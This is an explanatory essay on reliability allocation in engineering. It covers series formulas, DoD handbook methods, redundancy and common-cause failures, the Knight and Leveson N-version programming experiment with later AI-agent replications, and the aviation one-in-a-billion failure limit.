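# Reliability allocation: dividing a system's reliability goal among its parts, and whether the methods carry over to AI hazards

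## What reliability allocation is and where the methods came from

Reliability allocation, also called apportionment, is the engineering practice of dividing a reliability goal for a whole system into separate goals for its subsystems. Engineers do it early in a design, after the customer has decided how reliable the system must be and before several teams, often in different companies, start work on the subsystems.

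The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) uses a truck as its opening example. Suppose the buyer requires the truck to run for 1,000 hours, on average, between failures. The transmission's designers can't use that number as their target, because the engine, brakes and other parts can fail too. If the transmission alone failed every 1,000 hours on average, the truck would meet the requirement only if no other part ever failed. Before the designers can have a target, someone must decide what share of the allowed failures each part may cause.

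Allocation also helps managers. In an earlier military standard, *Reliability Program for Systems and Equipment Development and Production* (1980), the Department of Defense warned that without specific figures for engineers to design to, reliability becomes "a vague and undefined general objective for which nobody is responsible". Setting a goal for each subsystem makes someone responsible for meeting it. It also gives managers a way to measure progress and an early, rough idea of where money and staff will be needed. For a product with only a few parts, allocation may not be worth the effort.

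### Reliability, failure rate and mission time

Reliability (R) is the probability that an item works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Determination of Required Component Reliability from System Reliability Requirements*, a study that grew out of missile and weapon development, Breipohl (1960) interpreted this probability as a frequency, meaning that the share of successes settles near the stated number over a long series of repetitions. The definition therefore assumes that one could, at least in principle, run the item many times.

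A reliability goal applies to a stated length of operation, called the mission time, such as one flight or one day's driving. This time matters as much as the probability, because a truck with a reliability of 0.98 over a 20-hour trip has a much lower reliability over 200 hours.

The failure rate (λ) is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If it stays constant, the same fraction of the surviving items fails in every short interval, and the survivors dwindle exponentially:

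R(t) = exp(−λt)

The mean time between failures is then 1/λ. For the truck, 1,000 hours between failures means a failure rate of 0.001 per hour. The chance of running 1,000 hours without a failure is exp(−1), or about 37 percent, though people easily misread the figure as a promise of 1,000 trouble-free hours. The chance of finishing a 20-hour trip without a failure is about 98 percent. Assuming a constant rate leaves out the early failures of badly made items and the late failures of worn ones.

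A system's reliability figure also depends on what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard distinguished basic reliability, which counts every failure of an item over its whole life, from mission reliability, the item's ability to perform its required functions throughout one specified mission. A broken fuel gauge, for example, lowers a truck's basic reliability because a mechanic has to fix it, but it may not affect the truck's mission reliability. Contractors working under the standard's allocation task had to divide both reliability goals among the system's parts.

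### The series formulas

Most allocation methods start from a series system, which fails if any one of its subsystems fails. Breipohl pictured it as a line of switches: open one, and the current stops. Write R1 for the probability that subsystem 1 survives the mission, R2 for the same probability for subsystem 2, and so on up to subsystem n. The system survives only if every subsystem does. If the subsystems fail independently, meaning that a failure in one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the probabilities multiply:

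R = R1 · R2 · … · Rn

The product of the parts' reliabilities falls quickly as parts are added. A hundred parts with a reliability of 0.99 each make a system with a reliability of about 0.37. For the system to reach 0.90, each part would need a reliability of about 0.999.

Now suppose that every subsystem has a constant failure rate and runs for the whole mission. Each factor becomes exp(−λt) with that subsystem's own λ, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

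R = exp(−(λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)t)

The failure rate of the system is therefore the plain sum of the subsystems' rates:

λ = λ1 + λ2 + … + λn

This is why engineers so often restate a reliability goal as a failure rate before dividing it. A sum behaves like a budget. An example from the 1998 handbook shows the conversion. The goal, written R*, is a reliability of 0.90 over a mission of 20 hours. Setting exp(−20λ*) equal to 0.90 and solving gives

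λ* = −ln(0.90) / 20 ≈ 0.0053 failures per hour

or roughly 190 hours between failures. (The Department of Defense rounds this to 0.005, which makes the goal slightly stricter.) The 0.0053 is the failure budget, the total that the subsystems may share out among themselves.

Breipohl reached a similar sum without assuming constant rates. He worked directly with the probabilities of failure over the mission. For two failure events C and D, either of which stops the system, the exact formula is

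P(C or D) = P(C) + P(D) − P(C and D)

With independent probabilities of 0.01 each, this comes to 0.0199, against 0.02 for the plain sum. Engineers could estimate such probabilities to only one significant figure, so he dropped the last term. Because that term can never be negative, the plain sum is never less than the risk of a series system, whether or not the failures are independent. Keeping the sum within the goal is therefore safe even where the product formula would be wrong, provided that the individual probabilities are right.

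### One equation and n unknowns

Neither formula determines how to divide the budget. In its 1998 handbook, the Department of Defense writes the task as an inequality in which the system reliability that follows from the subsystems' goals must be at least R*. For a series system with no further restrictions, infinitely many sets of goals satisfy this inequality. Here are three invented ways to divide the budget just calculated among three subsystems. Rates are in failures per 1,000 hours, and the figures in brackets are the matching reliabilities over 20 hours.

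| Division | Subsystem A | Subsystem B | Subsystem C | Total rate | System reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 (0.918) | 0.50 (0.990) | 0.50 (0.990) | 5.27 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.27 (0.995) | 2.00 (0.961) | 3.00 (0.942) | 5.27 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 (0.980) | 2.00 (0.961) | 2.27 (0.956) | 5.27 | 0.90 |

All three divisions meet the goal exactly, but the second allows the team building subsystem A about one-sixteenth as many failures as the first does.

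Breipohl noted that with n failure events and one equation linking them, n − 1 of the values remain free. If ten events can each cause the system to fail, the designer can choose nine of the allowable probabilities freely (within the system's limit), and the tenth follows from the rest. To get a single answer, the designer has to add a constraint from outside the equation. Breipohl chose minimum cost because a weapon's specification already fixed its size, weight and time until production but not its exact cost, and because spending more on development, quality control and testing could be expected to increase reliability. Where cost was not the main concern, he suggested using another measure of value instead.

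Other constraints are possible, and each allocation method is a rule for choosing one of the infinitely many valid divisions. Engineers cannot prove a rule right by arithmetic, so they judge it by whether its results are sensible. For instance, a simple subsystem with a good record should get a higher reliability goal than a complicated one that has always given trouble. Setting goals this way means judging what the teams can achieve, which requires information beyond the system goal.

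### Where the methods came from

The Department of Defense, in the foreword to its 1998 handbook, traces the series formula to the German V-1 missile programme of the Second World War. It credits the mathematician Eric Pieruschka with observing that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. The formula is often named after Robert Lusser, another pioneer of the field. The Department also says that Wernher von Braun led the V-1 team, which is doubtful, since he is known for the V-2 rocket.

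Vacuum tubes, which amplified and switched signals in electronics before the transistor, made the problem pressing. Saleh and Marais (2006), in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, argue that statistics and mass production made reliability engineering possible and that the unreliability of the tubes made it emerge sooner. Under the series formula, a radar set with 400 tubes, each with a reliability of 0.999 over a mission, would complete the mission only about two times in three, even if nothing else in it failed.

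In 1947 Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC), the US airlines' communications company, joined Cornell University in a study of more than 100,000 tube failures. The armed services were also investigating, and in December 1950 the Defense Department set up an ad hoc group to study the reliability of electronic equipment. The department's *Progress report of Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment* (1952) covers the group's work up to early 1952. In August 1952 the department made the group permanent as the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, or AGREE. Saleh and Marais consider AGREE's 1957 report foundational to the birth of reliability engineering. The report also contained a method of reliability allocation that still bears the group's name.

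Three years after the AGREE report, Breipohl complained that engineers were still setting component requirements arbitrarily and vaguely. ARINC's research arm, meanwhile, had become a supplier of reliability methods to the military. It prepared the Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Management Handbook* (1964) for engineers in Air Force program offices. Some of the definitions in it might be controversial, according to its foreword. The 1998 handbook cites W. H. von Alven's 1964 textbook, *Reliability Engineering*, for the allocation method that carries ARINC's name, and a 1976 military design handbook for the method based on expert ratings.

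A 1980 military standard listed allocation as Task 202, one of the tasks a contract could include. A contractor assigned this task had to divide the system requirements down to whatever level the buyer specified and impose matching requirements on subcontractors and suppliers. The Department of Defense left the choice of method open. It noted that a number of methods would do, since all of them aimed to turn the system requirement into manageable smaller ones.

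The schemes went into the design handbook, whose October 1988 edition set out six: equal apportionment, AGREE, ARINC, feasibility of objectives, minimization of effort and dynamic programming. The introduction to the 1998 edition still refers to six approaches, but the edition omits AGREE and dynamic programming and describes only the other four. Only AGREE allowed for subsystems whose failure does not always cause the system to fail, and only dynamic programming, a step-by-step search for the lowest-cost combination, could handle subsystems that differ in how steeply their costs rise. The remaining four methods assume that any subsystem failure causes the system to fail, and the one that deals with cost uses the same cost curve for every subsystem.

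The Department of Defense issued the 1998 handbook as guidance only. If it is cited as a requirement, contractors do not have to comply.

### Five methods and three questions

Minimization of effort and dynamic programming both look for the division that costs least, so it makes sense to treat them as one method. That leaves five:

- Equal apportionment gives every subsystem the same reliability goal.
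- AGREE shares out the failure budget by the number of modules (standard building blocks) in each subsystem, and adjusts each share for the probability that the subsystem's failure makes the whole system fail.
- ARINC divides the budget in proportion to the failure rates that engineers have observed or predicted for each subsystem.
- The feasibility-of-objectives method replaces failure rates with scores from 1 to 10, which engineers assign for intricacy, state of the art, operating time and environment.
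- Cost-weighted allocation looks for the set of goals that meets the system's requirement at the lowest total cost or effort.

The methods differ most in what a user must know or assume before starting. The same is true of attempts to divide a limit on the risk from artificial intelligence among hazard sources, which are the models, deployments, developers or routes to harm that could cause the damage. Three questions reveal these assumptions.

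The product formula depends on the subsystems failing independently. One shared cause of failure, such as a power supply that feeds every unit, is enough to make the formula inaccurate.

The ARINC method requires known failure rates for the system's parts. Equal apportionment does not, and neither does the feasibility method, though it does need engineers with relevant experience.

Equal apportionment ignores the cost of making each subsystem more reliable, though the handbook's example of it assumes three subsystems that are equally expensive to develop. Cost-weighted allocation has to account for that cost. Breipohl needed two cost estimates for every failure event before he could allocate anything, and he admitted that the data behind such estimates were sparse.

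## Stating the goal and modelling the system before dividing it

All five methods divide a numerical reliability goal for the system, and assume a model of how subsystem failures combine to make the system fail. If the goal is vague or the model is wrong, every subsystem's goal will be flawed too, however carefully engineers do the division.

### What the goal has to specify

The Department of Defense states in the 1998 edition of its design handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, that a reliability goal must include a number, a definition of failure, the conditions of use, a time profile, and the test that will show whether the finished product meets the goal.

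Some failures are easy to define, such as a rocket motor not igniting. A radar, however, may lose range gradually, so someone has to decide how short the range must become before the radar counts as failed. For an example radar, the Department set the limit at 300,000 yards when searching at high power and 120,000 yards at low power. It wanted such limits set in advance so that nobody could explain away an awkward test result.

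The same radar has three reliability goals, one for each way of using it: a mean of 28 hours between failures in high-power search, a mean of 40 hours in low-power search, and a 0.98 probability of tracking properly for half an hour. If the failure rate is constant, the tracking goal is equivalent to a mean of about 25 hours between failures, so it matters little which form the goal takes. A mean can be misleading when the rate is not constant. Suppose, as an invented example, that one unit in ten fails as soon as someone switches it on and the rest last about 1,111 hours each. The mean life is 1,000 hours, which at a constant rate would imply a reliability of 0.999 over the first hour, but the actual reliability is 0.90. A mean is therefore a poor way to state a goal for equipment that must get through one particular mission. For a device that works only once, such as a missile, the goal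 can be a probability of success with no time attached.

The conditions of use include temperature, humidity, shock, vibration and the skill of the operators. A computer may sit in a temperature-controlled compartment of an aircraft while a missile hangs outside for three hours and ices over. Specifying extreme conditions just to be safe is expensive if the equipment will be used only indoors.

The demands on a system also vary over its hours of operation. One of the Department's examples is an aircraft's fire control system with a reliability goal of 0.9 over a six-hour mission. The system spends five of those hours on standby and only 15 minutes in the engagement. A designer who assumed six hours at full power would set needlessly strict goals for parts that work only during the engagement.

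Finally, the buyer has to say whether the number is a nominal value, which would satisfy them on average, or a minimum, below which the system is unacceptable. The Department preferred to state both. The choice determines the size of the failure budget to be allocated. In the earlier 20-hour example, moving from a minimum of 0.90 to a nominal value of 0.95 would roughly halve the budget, to 2.6 failures per 1,000 hours. If the designer divides the minimum and every team only just meets its goal, the system will be barely acceptable to the buyer.

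### Drawing the block diagram

A reliability block diagram shows which combinations of working parts keep the system working. The engineer draws an item in series with the others if its failure alone would stop the system, and draws two items in parallel if the system stops only when both have failed.

The right diagram depends on how failure is defined, so it may not look like the equipment. For example, a fuel pipe might have two valves, one behind the other. If failure means that fuel can't get through, the valves belong in series, because both have to open. If failure means that the crew can't shut the fuel off, they belong in parallel, because closing either one is enough. A system that works differently in different phases of a mission needs a separate diagram for each phase.

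How finely to divide the system depends on how much the designers know. The 1988 edition of the handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, describes five levels of diagram, from a whole weapon system down to single electronic parts. Planners can usually draw the top two levels before detailed design begins, and the Department considered those adequate for a first allocation. The designers of each block then treat its goal as their system goal and divide it among the blocks at the level below.

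In its 1998 handbook, the Department assumes for these diagrams that each block fails independently of the others, that the lines between blocks cannot fail, and that everything entering the system from outside stays within its specified limits. Because the lines cannot fail, cables and connectors need their own block or a place inside another one. Analysts must also state how they have treated software and human error.

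### A subsystem with a spare

Redundancy complicates allocation because two copies of a unit, either of which will do, don't have a constant failure rate even if each copy does. If each copy has reliability R and they fail independently, the pair has reliability

R + R − R · R = R(2 − R)

The 1988 handbook deals with this by replacing the redundant block with a single imaginary unit. In its example, three subsystems must all work, and the goal is a reliability of 0.75 over the 50 hours between maintenance visits. Subsystem 1 has an estimated 20,000 failures per million hours and subsystem 2 has 15,000. Subsystem 3 consists of one unit with a rate of 10,000, followed by two copies of another unit, each with a rate of 20,000, and only one of the copies has to work.

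Over 50 hours the single unit has a reliability of 0.607 and each copy 0.368. Subsystem 3 therefore has these reliabilities:

without the spare: 0.607 × 0.368 = 0.223

with the spare: 0.607 × 0.368 × (2 − 0.368) = 0.364

Without the spare, the subsystem's failure rate would be 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000. The Department scales this down by the ratio of the two reliabilities:

30,000 × 0.223 / 0.364 ≈ 18,400 failures per million hours

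(The handbook prints two figures for this result, 18,319 and 18,179.) Each subsystem then gets a share of the budget proportional to its rate, and its goal is 0.75 raised to the power of that share.

| Subsystem | Failures per million hours | Share of the total | Reliability goal at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.375 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.281 | 0.922 |
| 3 (with a spare) | 18,400 (equivalent) | 0.344 | 0.906 |

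The three goals multiply back to 0.75, but they would with any shares that add up to one, so this check doesn't test whether the equivalent rate is right. The scaling rule is unreliable. The constant rate that gives a reliability of 0.364 over 50 hours is −ln(0.364)/50, or about 20,200 per million hours, which is close enough to 18,400 to change the goals by less than 0.01. Over 10 hours, however, the rule would give about 25,400 when the true equivalent is about 13,300. It credits a spare with the least benefit over short missions, where a spare helps most. Calculating the rate directly as −ln(R)/T, where T is the mission time, avoids the problem.

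At the estimated failure rates, the system would have only about a 6% chance of surviving 50 hours. To meet their goals, the designers of subsystems 1 and 2 must cut each subsystem's failure rate by a factor of about nine. In subsystem 3, cutting each unit's rate by a factor of about 6.4 is enough if the two copies fail independently, because the spare compensates for some of the remaining failures.

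### Where independence matters

In a series system, independence matters surprisingly little. As Breipohl's sum showed, the risk can't exceed the separate failure probabilities added together, whether or not the failures are independent. Nor can it be lower than the largest of them:

largest of p1, …, pn ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pn

Here p1 is the probability that subsystem 1 fails during the mission, and so on. If ten subsystems each have a failure probability of 0.01 and fail independently, the system fails with probability 0.0956. If they always fail together, that probability drops to 0.01. The worst case is 0.10, when no two ever fail in the same mission. So an engineer who wrongly assumes independence here underestimates the system's failure probability by at most 0.0044.

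The sum is safe only if each probability is right for the conditions inside the system. Suppose a pump fails once in 100 missions on a test bench but three times in 100 when it sits beside a hot engine. A sum that uses the bench figure will be too low. The engineer can correct it by using the three-in-100 figure, without knowing how often the pump and the engine fail together.

Redundancy reverses the position, because now the system fails only when several things fail together. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 missions will both fail once in a million if they are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. The beta-factor model, a common way of allowing for this, writes β for the shared fraction and p for the failure probability of one channel:

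P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a millionth. The pair fails about once in 10,000 missions, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. A third channel would hardly help if the shared causes disabled it too.

The fraction of failures that channels share matters more when the channels are more reliable. In subsystem 3, after the designers have made their cuts, each copy still fails in about one in seven 50-hour periods. If the two copies share a tenth of those failures, the pair's failure probability rises from about 2 percent to about 3 percent, so ignoring the shared failures causes a much smaller error than a factor of a hundred.

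Engineers call such events common-cause failures. The cause may be a shared power supply, a mistake that a maintenance crew repeats on several parts, or a flaw in a common design. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guidance on modelling these events to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

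The nuclear industry has since collected the records needed to estimate the shared fraction. Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* describes estimates, updated periodically since the early 2000s, that are based on a database Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has found that when a plant has performed badly in some respect, an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the seriousness of the lapse. But analysts have to decide which components are similar enough to fail together, and the NRC has warned that uncertainty in this modelling could exaggerate the risk.

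The practical remedy in allocation is to draw the shared causes of failure as a separate block in series with the redundant pair, so that they can have their own reliability goal.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Copying a program doesn't protect against mistakes in it, because every copy fails on the same inputs. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming instead, in which several teams separately write a program from one specification. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority is tiny.

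Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the main experiment. Each got a different set so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Twenty-seven programs went into the main experiment, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A run counted as a failure if any of the program's 241 outputs differed from the reference.

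Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual programs' failure rates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

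Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults turned up in programs from both places. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program had to use. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

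Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory in 1985 that explains how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard and that a typical program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. (These numbers are invented.) Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs written separately will both fail on 1 percent × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in 10,000, and not on one in a million. That is the same penalty as a beta factor of 0.1, with no shared component at all. In general, writing θ for the chance that a random program fails on a given input,

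P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

so the programs would be independent only if every input were equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs written by different methods. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, a pair can do better than independence predicts.

### Replies and later experiments

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment, saying that the programming process was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the problem was too small to give programmers room to differ. Their own later study at UCLA used a 64-page specification, compared with six pages for the missile problem. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance in that study, they found only one identical pair. They argued that most of the faults in the 1986 programs would not have survived proper development methods.

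Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a majority vote is defeated when programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) later examined in detail how this happens. The UCLA study's published papers contained no test of independence, and its long specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for different designs.

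NASA led a further experiment with 20 programs from four universities, using development methods close to those at UCLA, and its researchers again rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. This result went against the critics, though their objection about method was fair to raise, since students working alone on a short program work differently from an aerospace company. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) write in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that hardware that wears out may well fail independently, but that one cannot simply assume the same of design faults in software.

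Voting still improves reliability, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. In their data, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while voting groups of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, a seventeenfold improvement. Based on the published failure counts, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million if their programs had failed independently.

More recent experiments have used programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether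 three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate the shared failures. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

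A single specification can't show how general the pattern is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, that share fell below 30 percent. The discussion of hazard sources returns to the wider question of whether AI systems themselves tend to fail together.

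Testing can reveal dependence of this size, but it can't rule out the much smaller amounts that matter for the most critical systems. US aviation rules, in practice, require critical systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours. At that rate, it would take about 114,000 years of operation on average to observe one failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at failure rates this low, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

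### When nothing fails

In her later work on safety, Leveson argued that many accidents, unlike those discussed so far, happen without any part failing, because parts that each do what their specifications require can be dangerous in combination.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that the legs had most likely jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and that the software had treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs had unfolded correctly and the software had met its requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

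A block diagram cannot represent this event, because its blocks are parts that work or fail and the lines between them have no probability of failure. Stricter goals for the legs, the sensors and the software would not have saved the lander, since each was already reliable by the ordinary definition. Knight and Leveson had noted that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, which the short programs in their experiment could not show.

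Defenders of probabilistic analysis reply that once analysts have recognised an interaction, they can add it to the model and estimate its probability, as they would for any other event. The product formula leaves out common-cause failures, for example, but nuclear analysts now routinely include them. Defenders also point out that engineers discover many interactions by looking systematically for ways a system can go wrong.

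The reply is convincing for interactions that recur often enough to leave records. It is much weaker for a new design, where nobody may have thought of the dangerous combination, and even a recognised one has no history to base a probability on. Engineers can allow for this by holding back part of the budget. With a permitted failure probability of 0.10, for example, they might divide 0.08 among the subsystems and keep 0.02 for interactions. The sum rule still applies, since an interaction is another way for the system to fail. But the 0.02 is a guess, and the teams building the subsystems can't be expected to meet it separately, so someone has to be responsible for how the parts behave together.

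## Equal shares by subsystem or by module: equal apportionment and AGREE

Once designers have a goal and a block diagram, the simplest method is to divide the goal equally. They can count subsystems, as in equal apportionment, or the modules inside them, as in AGREE.

### Equal apportionment

If n subsystems in series all have the same reliability, R_i, the reliability of the system is R_i multiplied by itself n times. Setting that product equal to the system's goal, R*, gives

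R_i = (R*)^(1/n)

The Department of Defense's example in *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* is a radio system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder, all of which must work. The system needs a reliability of 0.729, so each subsystem gets a goal of 0.90, the cube root of 0.729.

This also divides the failure budget equally. If failure rates are constant and every subsystem runs for the whole mission, each may have 1/n of the system's permitted failure rate. When the goal is close to 1, designers can skip taking the nth root and divide the permitted failure probability by n. A system with a goal of 0.99 may fail once in 100 missions, so if it has ten subsystems, each may fail about once in 1,000.

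The designer needs to know only the number of subsystems. The formula treats failures as independent, but this does little harm in a series system.

### The effect of counting differently

The result depends on where someone drew the lines between subsystems. Suppose the radio's designers redraw the transmitter as two blocks. The system now has four parts, and each must reach

0.729^(1/4) = 0.924

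The receiver and the coder have not changed, but their goals have become stricter. The transmitter as a whole now needs a reliability of only 0.924 × 0.924 = 0.854. A change to a drawing has raised its permitted chance of failure from 10 percent to almost 15 percent.

The goal for each half of the transmitter also depends on when the designers split it. If they give the transmitter a goal of 0.90 and then divide that equally between its halves, each half needs 0.949, the square root of 0.90. If they instead divide the radio's goal equally among four parts from the start, counting each half as one part, each half needs only 0.924.

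A team that helps to draw the block diagram therefore has a reason to ask for more blocks. Managers can guard against this by settling the diagram before anyone works out the goals, or by requiring blocks of similar size. The second remedy needs a measure of size, which equal apportionment does not have.

### Unequal difficulty, and the case for equal shares

Even when everyone agrees on the diagram, some subsystems are harder to build than others. The Department calls it "a prime weakness" of the method that the goals take no account of this. Suppose, to invent some figures, that with the money available the transmitter can reach 0.85, the receiver 0.90 and the coder 0.99. The radio's reliability would be

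0.85 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.757

which is comfortably above 0.729. Yet the transmitter team has missed its goal of 0.90, and its managers may spend money improving a transmitter that is already good enough. The coder team has far exceeded its goal and may see no reason to stay there. If it saved money by letting the coder slip to 0.90, it would still meet its goal, but the radio would drop to 0.69 and miss its own.

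The Department nevertheless considered equal shares reasonable when designers know only how many subsystems a system will have in series. With no information to tell the subsystems apart, any other division would favour one team for no reason. Equal apportionment also keeps the strictest subsystem goal as low as possible, because any unequal division that only just meets the system goal must set at least one subsystem a goal stricter than (R*)^(1/n). That is a sensible precaution if nobody knows which team will struggle. Both arguments are weak once designers learn that coders are easy to build and transmitters are not.

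### One in a billion

The best-known equal allocation comes from civil aviation. Regulators in the United States and Europe want each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each failure condition, and a single piece of equipment may contribute to several of them.

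The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history of the figure in its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, British regulators were deciding how safe the supersonic airliner Concorde had to be. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. They therefore reasoned that the combined probability of catastrophic failures in Concorde's systems should be no more than one in ten million per flight hour.

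A total like that is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed all the systems together. The British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10^−7 / 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour

Engineers responsible for one system could now compare its failure conditions with a fixed limit without waiting for anyone else's results. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure since.

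In its guidance on *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the neighbouring rules for large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the assumption of about 100 conditions was made "arbitrarily", a word it took from the older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*.

The total of one in ten million is less closely tied to accident records than the history suggests, since two accounts reach this round number from accident rates that differ fourfold. EASA, like the FAA, starts from one serious accident per million hours, so the total only requires new aircraft systems to be no worse than old ones. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per ten million, and in this version regulators chose one per ten million because they wanted safety to improve.

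### The dispute over the aviation figure

Whether or not the 100 is arbitrary, one can ask what the limit would mean for aircraft in service. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, quotes an answer from *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. They imagined a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. If 100 failure conditions all had the maximum permitted probability, the fleet could expect

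100 × 3,000 × 10^−7 = 0.03 catastrophic failures a year

or one in about 33 years. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never".

Fleets are much larger now. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. If each flew 3,000 hours a year and every condition was at its limit, that fleet would have a catastrophic failure about every three years on average. In the same discussion, Koopman (2024) calls one in a billion a legacy number. He thinks it could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is for no aircraft of a type ever to have such a failure. He adds that modern aircraft may also have more equipment that can fail catastrophically. If so, the assumed 100 is out of date, as well as the assumed fleet size.

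Koopman's second point matters because regulators do not adjust the limit to the number of catastrophic failure conditions an aircraft has. When the radio's designers split the transmitter in two, every part got a stricter goal so that the goal for the whole radio stayed at 0.729. In aviation the limit for each condition is fixed, so the total probability allowed rises with the number of conditions. An aircraft with 300 conditions could meet every limit and still have a total probability of three in ten million, three times what the British intended. An aircraft with 20 would have to keep its total to one in 50 million. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

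However, the accident record suggests that real aircraft have far fewer catastrophic failures than the limits allow. One contributor to the discussion estimated that a single failure condition at one in a billion would cause a catastrophe every six to ten years across all the world's airliners. Another, Derek Jones, objected that this is hardly "extremely improbable", the regulators' term for the category. But if 100 conditions were all at their limits, system failures would destroy ten or more airliners a year, and actual losses are far lower. So either most conditions must be well below the limit, or an airliner must have far fewer than 100 of them.

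The FAA has left the values unchanged because aircraft in service continue to be acceptably safe, and it does not regard the values as accident-rate goals. This safety record is a good reason to keep the rules as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for the number itself, because the FAA applies the number alongside other requirements that may contribute more to safety. The most important of these is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

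The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the US rule to bring it closer to EASA's, added another such requirement. It concerns catastrophes that need two failures, one of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. In an example from the accompanying guidance, the hidden failure has a probability of four in 1,000 of already being present, and the other has a probability of 2.5 in ten million of occurring during a flight. The probability of both is one in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because the FAA limits the hidden failure's probability to one in 1,000.

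Adding up the 100 shares in the aviation method is safe whether or not the conditions are independent, for the same reason Breipohl's sum was. But because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, engineers usually arrive at one in a billion by multiplying the probabilities of several failures, which requires the failures to be independent. The FAA warns that they may not be in practice, and asks for separate studies of equipment installed close together, of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and of errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several items at once.

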